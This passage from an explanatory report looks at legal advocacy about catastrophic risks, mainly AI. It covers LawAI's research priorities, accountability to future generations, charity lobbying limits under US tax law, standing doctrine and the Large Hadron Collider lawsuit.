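LawAI has also changed how it picks subjects. *Future frontiers for research in law and AI* (O'Keefe, Maas and Tay, 2025) gives four tests for new proposals from LawAI's longer-range team. A proposal should be anticipatory (responding to a reasonable forecast of what AI will bring), actionable despite uncertainty, accommodating to people with different views about AI, and ambitious enough to reduce a large risk while preserving the benefits. "Actionable" and "ambitious" are close to tractability and importance. The requirement to accommodate many worldviews is more distinctive, and it makes sense for a group that needs the support of lawmakers unfamiliar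 with effective altruism. There is no test for neglect, but the team plans to hand over each subject once it matures and start on another.

Their list of future subjects includes one prompted by a change in the technology. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, several authors and policymakers proposed closer official scrutiny, before release, of any model trained with a large amount of computing power. They assumed that training would need a few big data centres, which officials could easily watch. O'Keefe and colleagues think dispersed training and newer kinds of model have put this assumption in serious doubt, so they suggest studying how governments license scattered activities, such as driving and hunting.

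The stated mission has also changed. In its report on 2022, the Project said that its research "mitigates existential risk and promotes the flourishing of future generations". LawAI now says that it promotes security, welfare and the rule of law in the age of AI, a mission that does not require a view about future generations. The change may reflect a new audience as much as new beliefs. One of Bliss's interviewees said that advocates had to speak "a different dialect" with policy people.

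### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

Unlike ordinary clients, future people cannot tell a lawyer what to do, complain about the result or hire somebody else. For that reason, some of the advocates Bliss studied would not say that they represented future generations. Others tried to work out what future people would want. They concluded that people in any century will want the means of survival. They also concluded that future people will want to make their own choices, so the present generation should avoid changes that nobody can undo. Preventing extinction serves both wishes, but knowing them settles few practical disputes. For example, we still cannot tell whether future people would accept slower medical progress in return for a more cautious AI industry.

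Bliss suggested names for this kind of accountability at the Project's meetings. Members disliked "astronomical value accountability", a reference to the 10,000 trillion or so human lives that might lie ahead, because they thought it implied strong longtermism. Most of them doubted this view, which holds that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. One member suggested "internal accountability", meaning that advocates with no living constituency to answer to must rely on the integrity of their own moral reasoning.

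The weakness is that the advocates would be judging their own work. Some of them worried about this too, and tried to stay honest by thinking of people alive today. If they spent $5,000 on an event, they reminded themselves that the same money could have saved a child from a preventable illness.

Professional ethics offers these advocates little help. The American Bar Association's model rules, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, set out in detail what a lawyer owes a client, but Bliss found little beyond aspirational language in the preamble on what a lawyer owes a cause or the wider public. Judges sometimes appoint a guardian to speak for a child, or even for heirs who are not yet born, and can dismiss one who does the job badly, but nobody appointed these advocates. Some courts have protected future generations in climate cases, but that gives no one the power to correct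 an advocate who misjudges what future people need.

### When the client is real

Lawyers with living clients face a different problem, which is that the lawyers' ideals can conflict with what their clients want. Derrick Bell, a civil rights lawyer and scholar, gave the classic warning about this in his 1976 article "Serving Two Masters". As Bliss summarises it, the lawyers of the civil rights movement put racial integration first, while Black Southerners preferred to concentrate on the quality of their children's education.

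The same could happen in a case about a dangerous technology. A family might sue a laboratory over a death, with a charity paying for the case because it wants an appeal court to rule on strict liability. If the laboratory offers a generous settlement and the family accepts, the charity won't get its precedent. Under the model rules the client decides whether to settle, so the lawyer must pass on the offer and accept the family's decision. Subtler conflicts are harder to police. For example, a lawyer might frame the family's claim to help future cases when a narrower argument would give this family a better chance.

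Members of the Project expected such conflicts. In an internal report they said they wanted to avoid the "victimization" of plaintiffs that had occurred in some civil rights cases. An amicus brief largely avoids this danger because the group has no injured client to let down. The November suit reduces it because the plaintiffs are nonprofits that already share the lawyers' aims. Two organisations can still disagree about when to settle, however.

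LASST's fund for whistleblowers cannot avoid conflicts between the client's interests and the cause, because each applicant is a person with a job and a reputation to lose. An employee might do best by accepting a confidential settlement, while the public might gain more from a trial. AIWI describes the fund's legal advice as privileged, which means courts will not normally force the lawyer or the client to reveal it. A lawyer giving such advice owes loyalty to the employee. The cause has more influence earlier, when the fund decides whom to help. The fund gives priority to cases about the safety of the most advanced AI systems, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*. In April 2026, that directory entry marked the fund as inactive without explaining why.

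### Donors and colleagues

Donors pay for nearly all this work, and many of the people involved come from the same small community. The idea for the Project came out of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School, according to EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*. Before starting LASST, Whitmer was general counsel of Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects. Whitmer took that job after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had pledged much of a fortune once worth $29 billion to reducing existential risk, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

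The Legal Priorities Project applied for 14 grants between late 2019 and the end of 2022. Ten applications succeeded in full, three succeeded in part, and one was still pending. This high success rate suggests that donors and staff already agreed about what mattered. The Project also prepared a private version of its report on 2022, with confidential updates, for major donors and close collaborators. LawAI thanks foundations and individuals in its report on 2025 but does not name them, so readers cannot tell whether any of them have a financial interest in AI companies.

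None of this shows that a donor has told either group what to conclude. Donors can have influence without giving orders, because the groups that survive are those whose priorities they share. Staff who need next year's grant can also guess which findings would be unwelcome. Under the model rules, someone other than the client may pay a lawyer only if the client consents and the payer does not interfere with the lawyer's judgment. This protects a whistleblower whose legal fees a charity is paying, but it does not stop a donor from shaping the charity's agenda before any client appears.

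Hiring can further narrow the range of people involved. The Project advertised three posts in early 2022 and filled one. It had many highly qualified applicants, but most were "still very new to our priorities", and it especially wanted senior researchers who already knew about longtermism or existential risk. A small organisation has good reason to want people who can start at once, but this preference favours those who have already accepted the argument for its priorities.

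Bliss found that white men and people from richer countries were overrepresented in the wider movement, although the Project's own dozen or so members came from several continents. In a 2020 survey of effective altruists that he cites, about 70 per cent of respondents were men, 76 per cent were white, and the median age was 27. His interviewees thought this imbalance harmed both their work and their legitimacy. Some diplomats from poorer countries resisted proposals on existential risk, partly because they distrusted the countries where the theory came from.

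The Project supported new programmes in those regions. One member taught an eleven-week course to about sixty law students in Nairobi. He reported that some had found longtermism "almost ridiculous" at first, given the poverty and corruption around them, but that by the end they rated people in the far future as the group most deserving of concern. The course brought new people into the field, but it is less clear that it brought in new opinions, since the students' priorities changed and the Project's did not.

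### Dissent and uncertainty

The advocates' main safeguard against groupthink was a habit of arguing with one another. Members of the Project called for rounds of counterarguments in meetings and debated whether existential risk deserved priority at all. Some organisations in the field offered prizes for the best criticism of their conclusions. One interviewee said that "anyone who comes across as overly certain will be greeted with suspicion". Bliss wrote in his notes that the group questioned its assumptions far more than his academic colleagues did. The group also worked hard at being kind. It opened weekly meetings with a round of achievements and gratitude, which seemed to help people hear disagreement as a contribution rather than an attack.

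These habits caused problems. Discussions wandered, and one member pointed out that a group cannot change direction every few weeks. Another feared that people had become too nice to object. The habits also fit awkwardly with legal practice, because a lawyer who tells a court that she is 60 per cent sure of her case will probably lose it. The judge Richard Posner has criticised the profession for arguing towards conclusions chosen in advance.

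Other critics, including the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, think the wider community is less open than it believes, especially to challenges to its central conclusions. This is compatible with what Bliss saw, because people who share a starting point can argue freely about everything that follows from it. Somebody who thinks ranking causes is a mistake would probably not apply, and the Project's hiring record suggests they would struggle to get in.

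### Living people and future people

Criticism of the movement grew after Bankman-Fried's fall. According to Bliss, the most common complaint was that worrying about extinction draws attention away from present suffering and towards the fantasies of billionaire donors. Emily Frey and Noah Giansiracusa suggested in the *Boston Globe* that technology billionaires like the subject because it seems to call for their expertise. Lawmakers make a gentler version of the objection. One advocate said they often ask how they can think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". Bliss, who is not a neutral judge, considers the public criticism shallow and inaccurate.

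The advocates reply that their case does not depend on future people. A disaster that ended humanity would kill everyone alive at the time, and many of the same precautions would help prevent smaller disasters, which are more likely.

The arithmetic supports them over a wide range of estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six and ranked AI as the largest single source. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, thinks the total is probably below 1 per cent. Even a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, about five times the toll of COVID-19, which killed roughly one person in 500. Such estimates are highly speculative, and Bliss notes that they could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction.

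The size of a risk does not justify paying for a lawsuit unless the lawsuit reduces it. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that some health programmes save a life for about $4,500. To match that, a $1 million test case would have to prevent about 220 deaths in expectation, which it could do by lowering the chance of human extinction by one in 36 million. Advocates will find such a small reduction easy to believe in, but a sceptic can answer that nobody could ever observe it, so no result would show that the advocates were wrong.

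## How does legal advocacy differ from lobbying?

The November plaintiffs have asked a judge to stop five companies from developing new AI models. A legislature could pass a law with the same effect, and a charity could campaign for one. Under American tax law, a charity can spend its entire budget on the lawsuit but only a limited share on the campaign.

### Where tax law draws the line

LASST and LawAI are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. They are exempt from income tax, and their donors can deduct gifts. In return, they cannot support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying cannot be a substantial part of their work.

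Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation. The statute, in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code § 4911*, limits "legislation" to acts, bills, resolutions and similar measures before Congress, a state legislature or a local council, plus public votes such as ballot initiatives. The Treasury's regulation, in eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, describes two forms of lobbying:

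- Direct lobbying is a message to a legislator, a legislator's staff or another official who helps to write legislation. It must refer to a specific bill or proposal and take a view on it.
- Grass-roots lobbying is a message to the public that refers to a specific bill or proposal, takes a view on it and urges people to act, for example by writing to their senators.

In its campaign against sexual deepfakes, Encode joined another group in leading more than 30 organisations in a letter asking leaders of the House of Representatives to pass two named bills, which is direct lobbying. The two groups also launched a public petition for the same bills, which is grass-roots lobbying.

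The regulation does not count courts, executive departments or administrative agencies as legislative bodies, so lawsuits, amicus briefs, petitions to an attorney general and comments on draft regulations all fall outside the definition of lobbying. The test depends on who receives the request and what it concerns, regardless of how much it affects public policy. In one of the regulation's examples, a state has just passed a law requiring day care providers to have a licence, and an organisation sends the licensing agency detailed rules that it would like the agency to adopt. This is not lobbying, even though the rules could bind every provider in the state.

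Treaties are an exception. A treaty that will need the Senate's consent counts as legislation once the President's representative starts negotiating the American position, so a charity working on international AI rules could be lobbying without realizing it long before any senator sees a text.

### Research that takes sides

Charities may also publish "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research" without counting it as lobbying. Despite the name, the analysis can favour a bill, but it must set out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. The charity also can't distribute it only to people on one side of the issue.

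In eCFR's examples, a report that weighs the advantages and disadvantages of pesticides qualifies as nonpartisan analysis even if it calls for prompt legislation, but a fact sheet that omits experiments with contrary results does not. A balanced study may name the undecided senators on a committee, but it becomes lobbying if it tells readers to write to them. If a charity later mails its study with such an appeal, it may have to count some of the research costs as lobbying expenses too, unless it had already distributed the study widely without the appeal.

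Another exception covers technical advice to a legislature, but only if a committee or other official body asks for it in writing. A request from one senator's aide is not enough. The exception matters for a group like LawAI, which says it turns "vague wish lists into concrete text". Drafting a clause at a committee's written request is exempt, but sending the same clause unasked to a legislator with a recommendation to adopt it is lobbying, unless the clause is part of a balanced analysis.

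### How much a charity may spend

By default, the IRS, the federal tax authority, decides whether a charity's lobbying is substantial by looking at all the circumstances, including the hours that staff and volunteers put in. No figure marks the limit, and a single year of excessive lobbying can cost a charity its tax exemption. Most charities can avoid this uncertainty by filing a form to choose the expenditure test in section 501(h). This test counts only money, so unpaid volunteers' time is free. IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the scale:

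| Annual spending on charitable purposes | Ceiling on lobbying |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of the amount over $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of the amount over $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of the amount over $1.5 million |
| Over $17 million | $1 million |

For a charity that spends $2 million a year, the sum goes as follows:

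1. The first $1.5 million of spending gives a ceiling of $225,000.
2. The other $500,000 adds 5 per cent of itself, or $25,000, which makes $250,000.
3. No more than a quarter of that, $62,500, may go on grass-roots lobbying.

If the charity spent $300,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25 per cent tax on the $50,000 above its overall ceiling, or $12,500. If it instead spent $100,000 on petitions and did no other lobbying, it would stay under that ceiling but exceed the grass-roots limit by $37,500 and owe $9,375 in tax. A charity that lobbies too much over a four-year period can lose its tax exemption.

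LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025. If it has chosen this test and all of that spending counts, its lobbying limit was $405,000, or about 8 per cent of its budget. The cost of a lawsuit, however large, would not have counted toward that limit. Congress set the scale in 1976 and has never raised it, so inflation has cut the real value of the $1 million cap by more than four-fifths. Companies face no such limit, but they generally cannot deduct lobbying expenses.

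### Conditions on charities that sue

Charities that do a lot of litigation must meet other conditions. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 92-59* (1992) sets guidelines for what it calls public interest law firms, whose cases must serve a broad public interest. Suits for an injunction against private action that broadly affects the public can qualify, and the November case seems to fit that description.

A public interest law firm should not normally represent someone with enough money at stake to justify hiring a private lawyer. It may still file an amicus brief in that person's case if the public has a large interest in the result. In *Musk v. Altman*, for example, Elon Musk can afford private lawyers, but the future of OpenAI's charitable mission matters to many other people.

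Several conditions concern money and control. Fees from clients and losing opponents together may cover no more than half the cost of the firm's legal work over five years, and the firm may not consider the chance of a fee when choosing cases. Staff lawyers must receive ordinary salaries. The firm cannot help donors deduct the cost of litigation that benefits them privately, so an AI company could not deduct money it gave a charity to sue a rival for the company's own benefit. A board that represents the public interest must set policy, and neither the firm's employees nor its litigators may control that board.

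The firm must also describe its cases to the IRS every year and explain how each would benefit the public. The IRS's *Audit Technique Guide for Public Interest Law Firms* tells examiners to read board minutes, internal memoranda, briefs and transcripts of broadcasts by the firm's lawyers. These checks partly address the worry that advocates for future people are accountable to nobody, but they are much better at detecting private profit than a poor choice of cause. The firm also remains subject to the limits on lobbying.

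### A separate organisation for lobbying

A group that wants to lobby more can organise under section 501(c)(4), which covers social welfare organisations. These organisations can lobby in support of their purpose without a spending limit, but their donors generally get no charitable deduction. Many charities therefore work alongside a 501(c)(4) affiliate, which needs its own accounts and its own money for lobbying. A second charity would not increase the amount they could spend on lobbying if one controlled the other's positions on legislation, because the two would share a single allowance.

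Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* describes Encode as a 501(c)(4) that has hired an outside lobbying firm. Paid lobbyists in Washington must disclose their clients and the subjects they lobby on, and a U.S. Senate filing lists defence among the subjects for Encode. A charity's lawyers do not have to register as lobbyists to file a lawsuit, but the complaint names the plaintiffs and states what they want.

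### Litigation as political expression

Tax law separates lawsuits from lobbying, but the Supreme Court has recognised that both can be political. The leading case arose from Virginia's resistance to school desegregation. In 1956 the state passed several laws against the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, including one that banned "improper solicitation" of legal business. The NAACP found people willing to challenge segregation and supplied them with lawyers. At some meetings it asked people to sign blank forms authorising it to sue in their names.

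In *NAACP v. Button* (1963), Justice William Brennan of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected this work. He wrote that litigation was "a form of political expression" for the NAACP, and might be the only practical way for a minority to seek redress. Groups that cannot get what they want through elections often turn to the courts, as opponents of the New Deal did in the 1930s.

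Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for three dissenters, agreed that people may join together to go to court. But he considered litigation conduct as well as speech, and thought Virginia could regulate it to protect clients. He imagined a Black parent who preferred to negotiate with the local school board because a direct attack on segregation might close the schools for years. Harlan thought a lawyer whom the NAACP paid and directed could not advise that parent with undivided loyalty. Derrick Bell made much the same criticism of civil rights lawyers thirteen years later.

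The Court later applied *Button* to trade unions that helped their members find lawyers, so the protection extends beyond civil rights cases. In 1978 it also protected nonprofit lawyers who approach possible plaintiffs for litigation that is a form of political expression. A state would therefore struggle to punish a group like LASST just for organising a test case. But a plaintiff must still prove standing, and a judge can still penalise a baseless claim.

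### What each forum can offer

Courts and legislatures differ in what they can do and in what they demand from advocates.

| | Court | Legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | The defendant must respond, and the judge must rule | Nobody; a committee can let a bill die |
| What advocates can ask for | A remedy that existing law allows, against the parties to the case | Any rule that the constitution permits, for a whole industry |
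| Evidence | Facts that meet the rules of evidence and survive the other side's challenge | Anything that persuades lawmakers, including forecasts and polls |
| Speed | Sometimes weeks for an emergency order; often years for a final judgment | Days in a crisis; otherwise months, years or never |
| Openness | Most filings and rulings are public; many settlements are not | Votes and most hearings are public; meetings with lobbyists usually are not |
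| Duties of the advocate | Candour to the judge and no frivolous claims | Disclosure for paid lobbyists; fewer professional duties for those who are not lawyers |

Lawsuits appeal to small groups with no political influence mainly because a judge has to rule. A company can ignore a charity's report, but it risks losing by default if it ignores a lawsuit. The ruling may still avoid the question the plaintiffs care about, as the Marshall Islands found at the World Court.

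Encode had an easier time with nuclear weapons in Congress than the Marshall Islands had in court. It worked with the armed services committees on a provision of the defence act for 2025. According to Encode, the provision made it official policy that launching a nuclear weapon must always require positive human action by the President. Encode did not have to show an injury or a broken treaty, and no court could have written such a rule for a danger that had not yet arisen. The provision is much narrower than the disarmament the Marshall Islands sought, and the account of Encode's influence comes from Encode itself.

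Predictions also carry different weight in legislatures and courts. A lawmaker can decide that Dario Amodei's estimate of the chance of disaster is reason enough for a bill. The November plaintiffs must connect the estimate to a breach of California law, and the companies' lawyers can attack each step of the argument.

Professional rules make some kinds of exaggeration riskier in court than in lobbying. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement to a judge, and must reveal a binding precedent directly against the client if the other side has missed it. A lobbyist who is not a lawyer can leave the best counterargument out of a meeting. A lawyer representing a client at an official legislative hearing still has most of the duty of candour that applies in court. The rules also forbid frivolous claims, but they allow good-faith arguments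 for changing the law, so LASST has room to argue for strict liability in pathogen research.

### Groups that do both

Some of these organisations are not simply litigators or lobbyists. LawAI says it talks frequently with decision-makers about what they need, and its advice can shape a bill even when tax law does not count it as lobbying. Public Citizen, a plaintiff in the November suit, also signed the deepfake letter to the House and says that litigation can "impact policy".

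At Encode, one lawyer, Nathan Calvin, does both legal advocacy and lobbying. The Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin* describes him as general counsel and vice president of state affairs, a central figure behind California's AI safety law SB 53, and the leader of Encode's scrutiny of OpenAI's restructuring. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Encode had three full-time employees when Calvin publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation, in a dispute that involved subpoenas.

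Combining legal advocacy with lobbying has advantages. A lawyer who has argued over the meaning of a vague statute knows which words to avoid in the next bill, and a lobbyist may learn from a lawsuit what a company has been hiding. But the combination also makes advocates harder to judge. Someone reading a legal analysis of a bill may not know that the group that published it is campaigning for the bill or suing the companies the bill would regulate.

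### Does litigation bypass democracy?

The democratic objection to a case like the November suit is that one judge would decide how fast a whole society adopts a technology. Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) mentions AI's stock market gains alongside fears that it could escape human control. Lawmakers can weigh both, hear from users, workers and patients who are not parties to the lawsuit, and choose a compromise, such as slower development with money for the people it hurts. Voters can then remove them. California elects its trial judges too, but a judge is supposed to apply the law even when voters dislike the result.

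Legal advocacy is usually distinguished from lobbying on the grounds that courts enforce rules that legislatures made. LASST's work in *xAI v. Bonta* supports this distinction well. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that compelled disclosure violates the First Amendment. The trial judge declined to suspend it, and xAI appealed. S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes how LASST and 28 scholars and civil society groups then urged the appeal court to uphold the law. LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) defended the legislature's decision against a company that wanted judges to override it.

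The reply is weaker when the rule is old or vague. Congress plainly meant federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, so a judge who ordered a missing study was following its instruction. California's ban on unfair business practices is much less specific, and its drafters were not thinking about AI that might escape human control. A judge who used it to freeze five companies' research would be making most of the decision alone. Judges largely created strict liability for dangerous activities, though a legislature can change it.

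*Button* offers another defence, that some people have no realistic way to win through politics. In 1963, Virginia made it very hard for Black citizens to vote. The November plaintiffs, by contrast, can lobby, and Public Citizen advertises an article headed "Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately". If that headline is right, their complaint is that lawmakers are slow or too close to the industry. This is a reason to distrust the legislature, but it does not make the plaintiffs a powerless minority. Future people cannot vote, but they did not choose these plaintiffs to speak for them.

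In most of these cases, the legislature can also rewrite the statute after a court has interpreted it, though it cannot overturn a ruling that the Constitution forbids a law. California's voters did this themselves in 2004, when they narrowed the state's unfair competition law by ballot initiative. If the November plaintiffs won, the companies would almost certainly ask state or federal lawmakers to undo the ruling, and the charities would have to start lobbying to defend it.

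## Can anyone sue to stop a catastrophe before it happens?

Hardly anyone can sue in federal court to stop a catastrophe before it happens, because the judge must dismiss the case unless the plaintiff has standing, however alarming the danger. State courts often apply looser rules, and attorneys general can usually sue on the public's behalf without showing that they have lost anything themselves.

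### What a federal plaintiff must show

Article III of the Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court has interpreted those words to mean that a plaintiff must show three things:

1. **Injury.** The plaintiff has suffered, or is about to suffer, a harm that is real and personal. A strong objection to what the defendant is doing does not count.
2. **Causation.** The harm comes from the defendant's conduct, and not from the independent choice of somebody outside the case.
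3. **Remedy.** A ruling for the plaintiff would probably prevent or repair the harm.

Anyone who wants an injunction must also show that they are likely to suffer future harm. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked unconscious could claim damages, but he could not get an order against chokeholds because he had not shown that the police were likely to choke him again.

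In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court considered how likely a future harm must be for someone to sue over it. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups were challenging a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They regularly spoke to people the government would want to monitor, and some had begun travelling overseas to avoid using the telephone. The Court held, by five votes to four, that they had no standing. A threatened injury had to be "certainly impending", and theirs depended on five guesses, including that the government would target their contacts, would use this particular law, and would get a special court's permission. The travel costs did not give them standing either, because plaintiffs cannot create it by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm.

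A year later the Court applied a less demanding test in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). An anti-abortion group wanted to repeat accusations about how a congressman had voted, and an Ohio law made false campaign statements a crime. Nobody had prosecuted the group, but all nine justices let it sue because a "substantial risk" of harm can be enough and a state panel had already found probable cause that the group's earlier accusations broke the law.

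The Court has never said how likely a harm must be to count as a substantial risk. In both cases it was predicting what officials would do, and in *Driehaus* it could look at past enforcement. There is no comparable record for a machine permanently escaping human control.

An organisation can sue on behalf of a member who has standing, or over harm to the organisation itself, but *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) narrowed the second option. Medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged federal decisions that made the abortion pill mifepristone easier to get, arguing that the decisions forced them to spend money on studies and public campaigns. The Court unanimously held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". Groups can still sue if the defendant disrupts their existing services, as when a landlord lied to a housing charity about vacant flats.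 A small legal group that briefs the public about AI would have trouble fitting that exception. The 1973 breeder ruling, which let scientists sue because they would have less to tell the public, might no longer be good law after the 2024 decision.

### When a risk of 1 in 200,000 was enough

Courts have sometimes accepted very small risks as grounds to sue. The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, had banned it from 2005 except for critical uses. EPA allowed American growers an exemption that the Council, an environmental charity, considered too generous. The Council's expert estimated that 16.8 million pounds of new methyl bromide would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

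The court first dismissed the case because the risk to any one member in a given year was trivial. On a request for rehearing, EPA's own expert explained that annual figures made little sense here and a lifetime figure was more appropriate. EPA put each person's lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer at 1 in 129,000, and the pesticide industry put it at 1 in 200,000. The Council had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would get cancer because of the rule. That was enough for standing, though the court expressed no opinion on whether judges should generally decide standing this way.

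Standing only gets a plaintiff a hearing, and the Council still lost. It had accused EPA of ignoring decisions that the treaty's member countries made at later meetings, but the court held that American judges could not enforce those decisions.

### From skin cancer to the end of the world

Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing everybody. Each member of a large charity then faces the same personal risk as the Council's members did, but the risk to the group is different because the experiment would kill all of them or none.

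| For a group of 500,000 members | Separate cases of cancer | One catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each member | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected number harmed | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance that at least one member is harmed | About 92% | 0.0005% |

Each member's risk of cancer is largely independent of the others', so a large enough group will almost certainly include a victim. A catastrophe would kill all the members or none, so adding members does not make an injury more likely. The court in the methyl bromide case did not have to decide whether standing depends on the near-certainty that some member will suffer or on exposure to the danger itself. Under the first reading, the ruling does not support a suit over a small chance of disaster. Under the second, the two kinds of risk are equivalent.

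Later rulings have taken a narrower view of who can sue over a risk of future harm. Public Citizen, now a plaintiff in the November suit against the AI companies, once challenged a federal rule on warning lights for underinflated tyres, arguing that the rule was too weak and made its 130,000 members more likely to be hurt in a crash. The D.C. Circuit (2007) asked for more evidence before deciding whether it could sue. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote that plaintiffs must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included. Public Citizen could not show both, and it lost the following year.

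In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to infer from the Sierra Club's size, more than 700,000 members, that some of them were bound to visit the forests at issue. It required named members with definite plans to visit. The law professor Bradford Mank (2010) expected the decision to matter most in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for western states including California and Hawaii, which had been more willing to let such plaintiffs sue.

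However, some estimates of the risk are high enough that its size would not be the main obstacle to a lawsuit. Dario Amodei's figure of 25 per cent would count as substantial by any standard. The companies would instead argue that the number is a guess, that it covers decades and many developers, and that no plaintiff can show how much of the risk comes from any one developer.

It is less clear whether it matters that everyone shares the danger. Federal courts reject "generalized grievances", such as a citizen's wish that the government obey the law, but they do not require an injury to be rare. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gases because rising seas were taking its own coastline, even though climate change affects the whole world. Dying in a global disaster is about as personal as an injury can be, but the difficulty is proving that the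 disaster is likely.

### The Large Hadron Collider

On 21 March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring of magnets near Geneva in which physicists were about to smash particles together. The court's decision, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), sets out their three theories. The collisions might start a chain reaction that converted the Earth into a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter. They might make a tiny black hole that the planet would fall into, or create a magnetic monopole, a particle with only one magnetic pole, and set off another runaway reaction. The plaintiffs acknowledged that scientists had competing theories about what would happen.

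The plaintiffs made the more modest legal claim that the American agencies helping to pay for the collider had not published the environmental impact statement that federal law requires. They also relied on two European statements about precaution, which the judge dismissed at the hearing because neither was part of American law. CERN, the European laboratory that owned the collider, did not take part in the case and disputed that the plaintiffs had served it properly.

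The government replied that the plaintiffs had no standing, that the court could not order anything useful, and that they had sued too late. According to Ashley Tan, writing for a Michigan law journal's website, the government argued that Sancho had no injury of his own because the collider would have to destroy the entire world to affect him. On this view, no private person could sue to prevent the destruction of the world.

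Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case on 26 September because the American contribution did not make the collider a "major Federal action". She did not decide whether the plaintiffs had standing or whether the collider was safe. The United States had paid $531 million, less than 10 per cent of the stated construction cost, and had helped to build 38 of about 1,890 magnets. It could attend CERN's council but not vote. Gillmor recognised that the scientific debate concerned more than just physicists, but thought Congress had not passed the environmental statute to have that debate held in federal court. CERN had already sent the first beams round the collider on 10 September, and a fault had stopped the machine nine days later.

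Wagner appealed. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit decided the question of standing, which Gillmor had left open, and held that Wagner failed all three parts of the test. His claim that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences" did not show a credible threat. The American government's failure to write a report could not cause the Earth's destruction, since CERN ran the machine. And a ruling against the agencies would not stop CERN, which was not a party. The judges marked the opinion non-precedential, so it does not bind later courts.

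The second and third reasons are hard to dispute. The first is less satisfying, because the judges did not explain how they knew the threat was not credible.

### Judging experts who have a stake

Most of the particle physicists qualified to judge whether the collider was safe either worked on it or wanted its results. The government's evidence came from an official who managed the American contribution, and he attached a safety review by CERN's own assessment group that found "no basis for any concerns". Three outside physicists, including the Nobel laureates Sheldon Glashow and Frank Wilczek, filed a brief. When Wagner appealed, the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) filed another for physicists who thought he had wrongly presented their earlier submission as support for his case.

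In "The Black Hole Case" (2009), law professor Eric Johnson argued that courts should be able to review such a danger by examining the people and reasoning behind the safety claim, without choosing between rival equations. A judge could ask the kinds of questions lawyers routinely put to witnesses: whether the underlying theory might be wrong, whether the calculations might contain mistakes, whether the reviewers had been too trusting, and whether money, careers or friendships had influenced them.

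One reason for caution was that the physicists' argument had changed. CERN had earlier relied on theory, which predicted that any black hole the collider made would evaporate almost at once. When some theorists questioned this, the physicists gave more weight to an argument from observation: cosmic rays with more energy than the collider's beams have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. Critics answered that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, while one made by the collider might stay. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano replied that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to trap black holes made by cosmic rays, yet have survived. A judge could follow that exchange without a physics degree. It favours the collider because this last argument depends much less on disputed theory, though Mangano worked at CERN.

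A low estimate of danger is only as reliable as the argument for it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about the collider in "Probing the Improbable" (2010):

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(argument is sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(argument is flawed)

Suppose, using invented figures, that experts put the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that their reasoning contains a serious mistake, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the overall risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the experts' estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. A court could therefore learn more from asking how carefully outsiders had checked the argument than from hearing the experts repeat their estimate. The method's main weakness is that nobody knows how likely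 a disaster is if the experts are wrong.

The rules of evidence only partly deal with this. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a federal judge must decide whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the opinion. The judge considers whether anyone can test the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, and whether the field generally accepts it. The last factor favours the majority, which is usually sensible but gives little protection when most of the field wants the experiment to go ahead. A financial interest does not normally keep an expert out of court, so the other side has to expose it in cross-examination.

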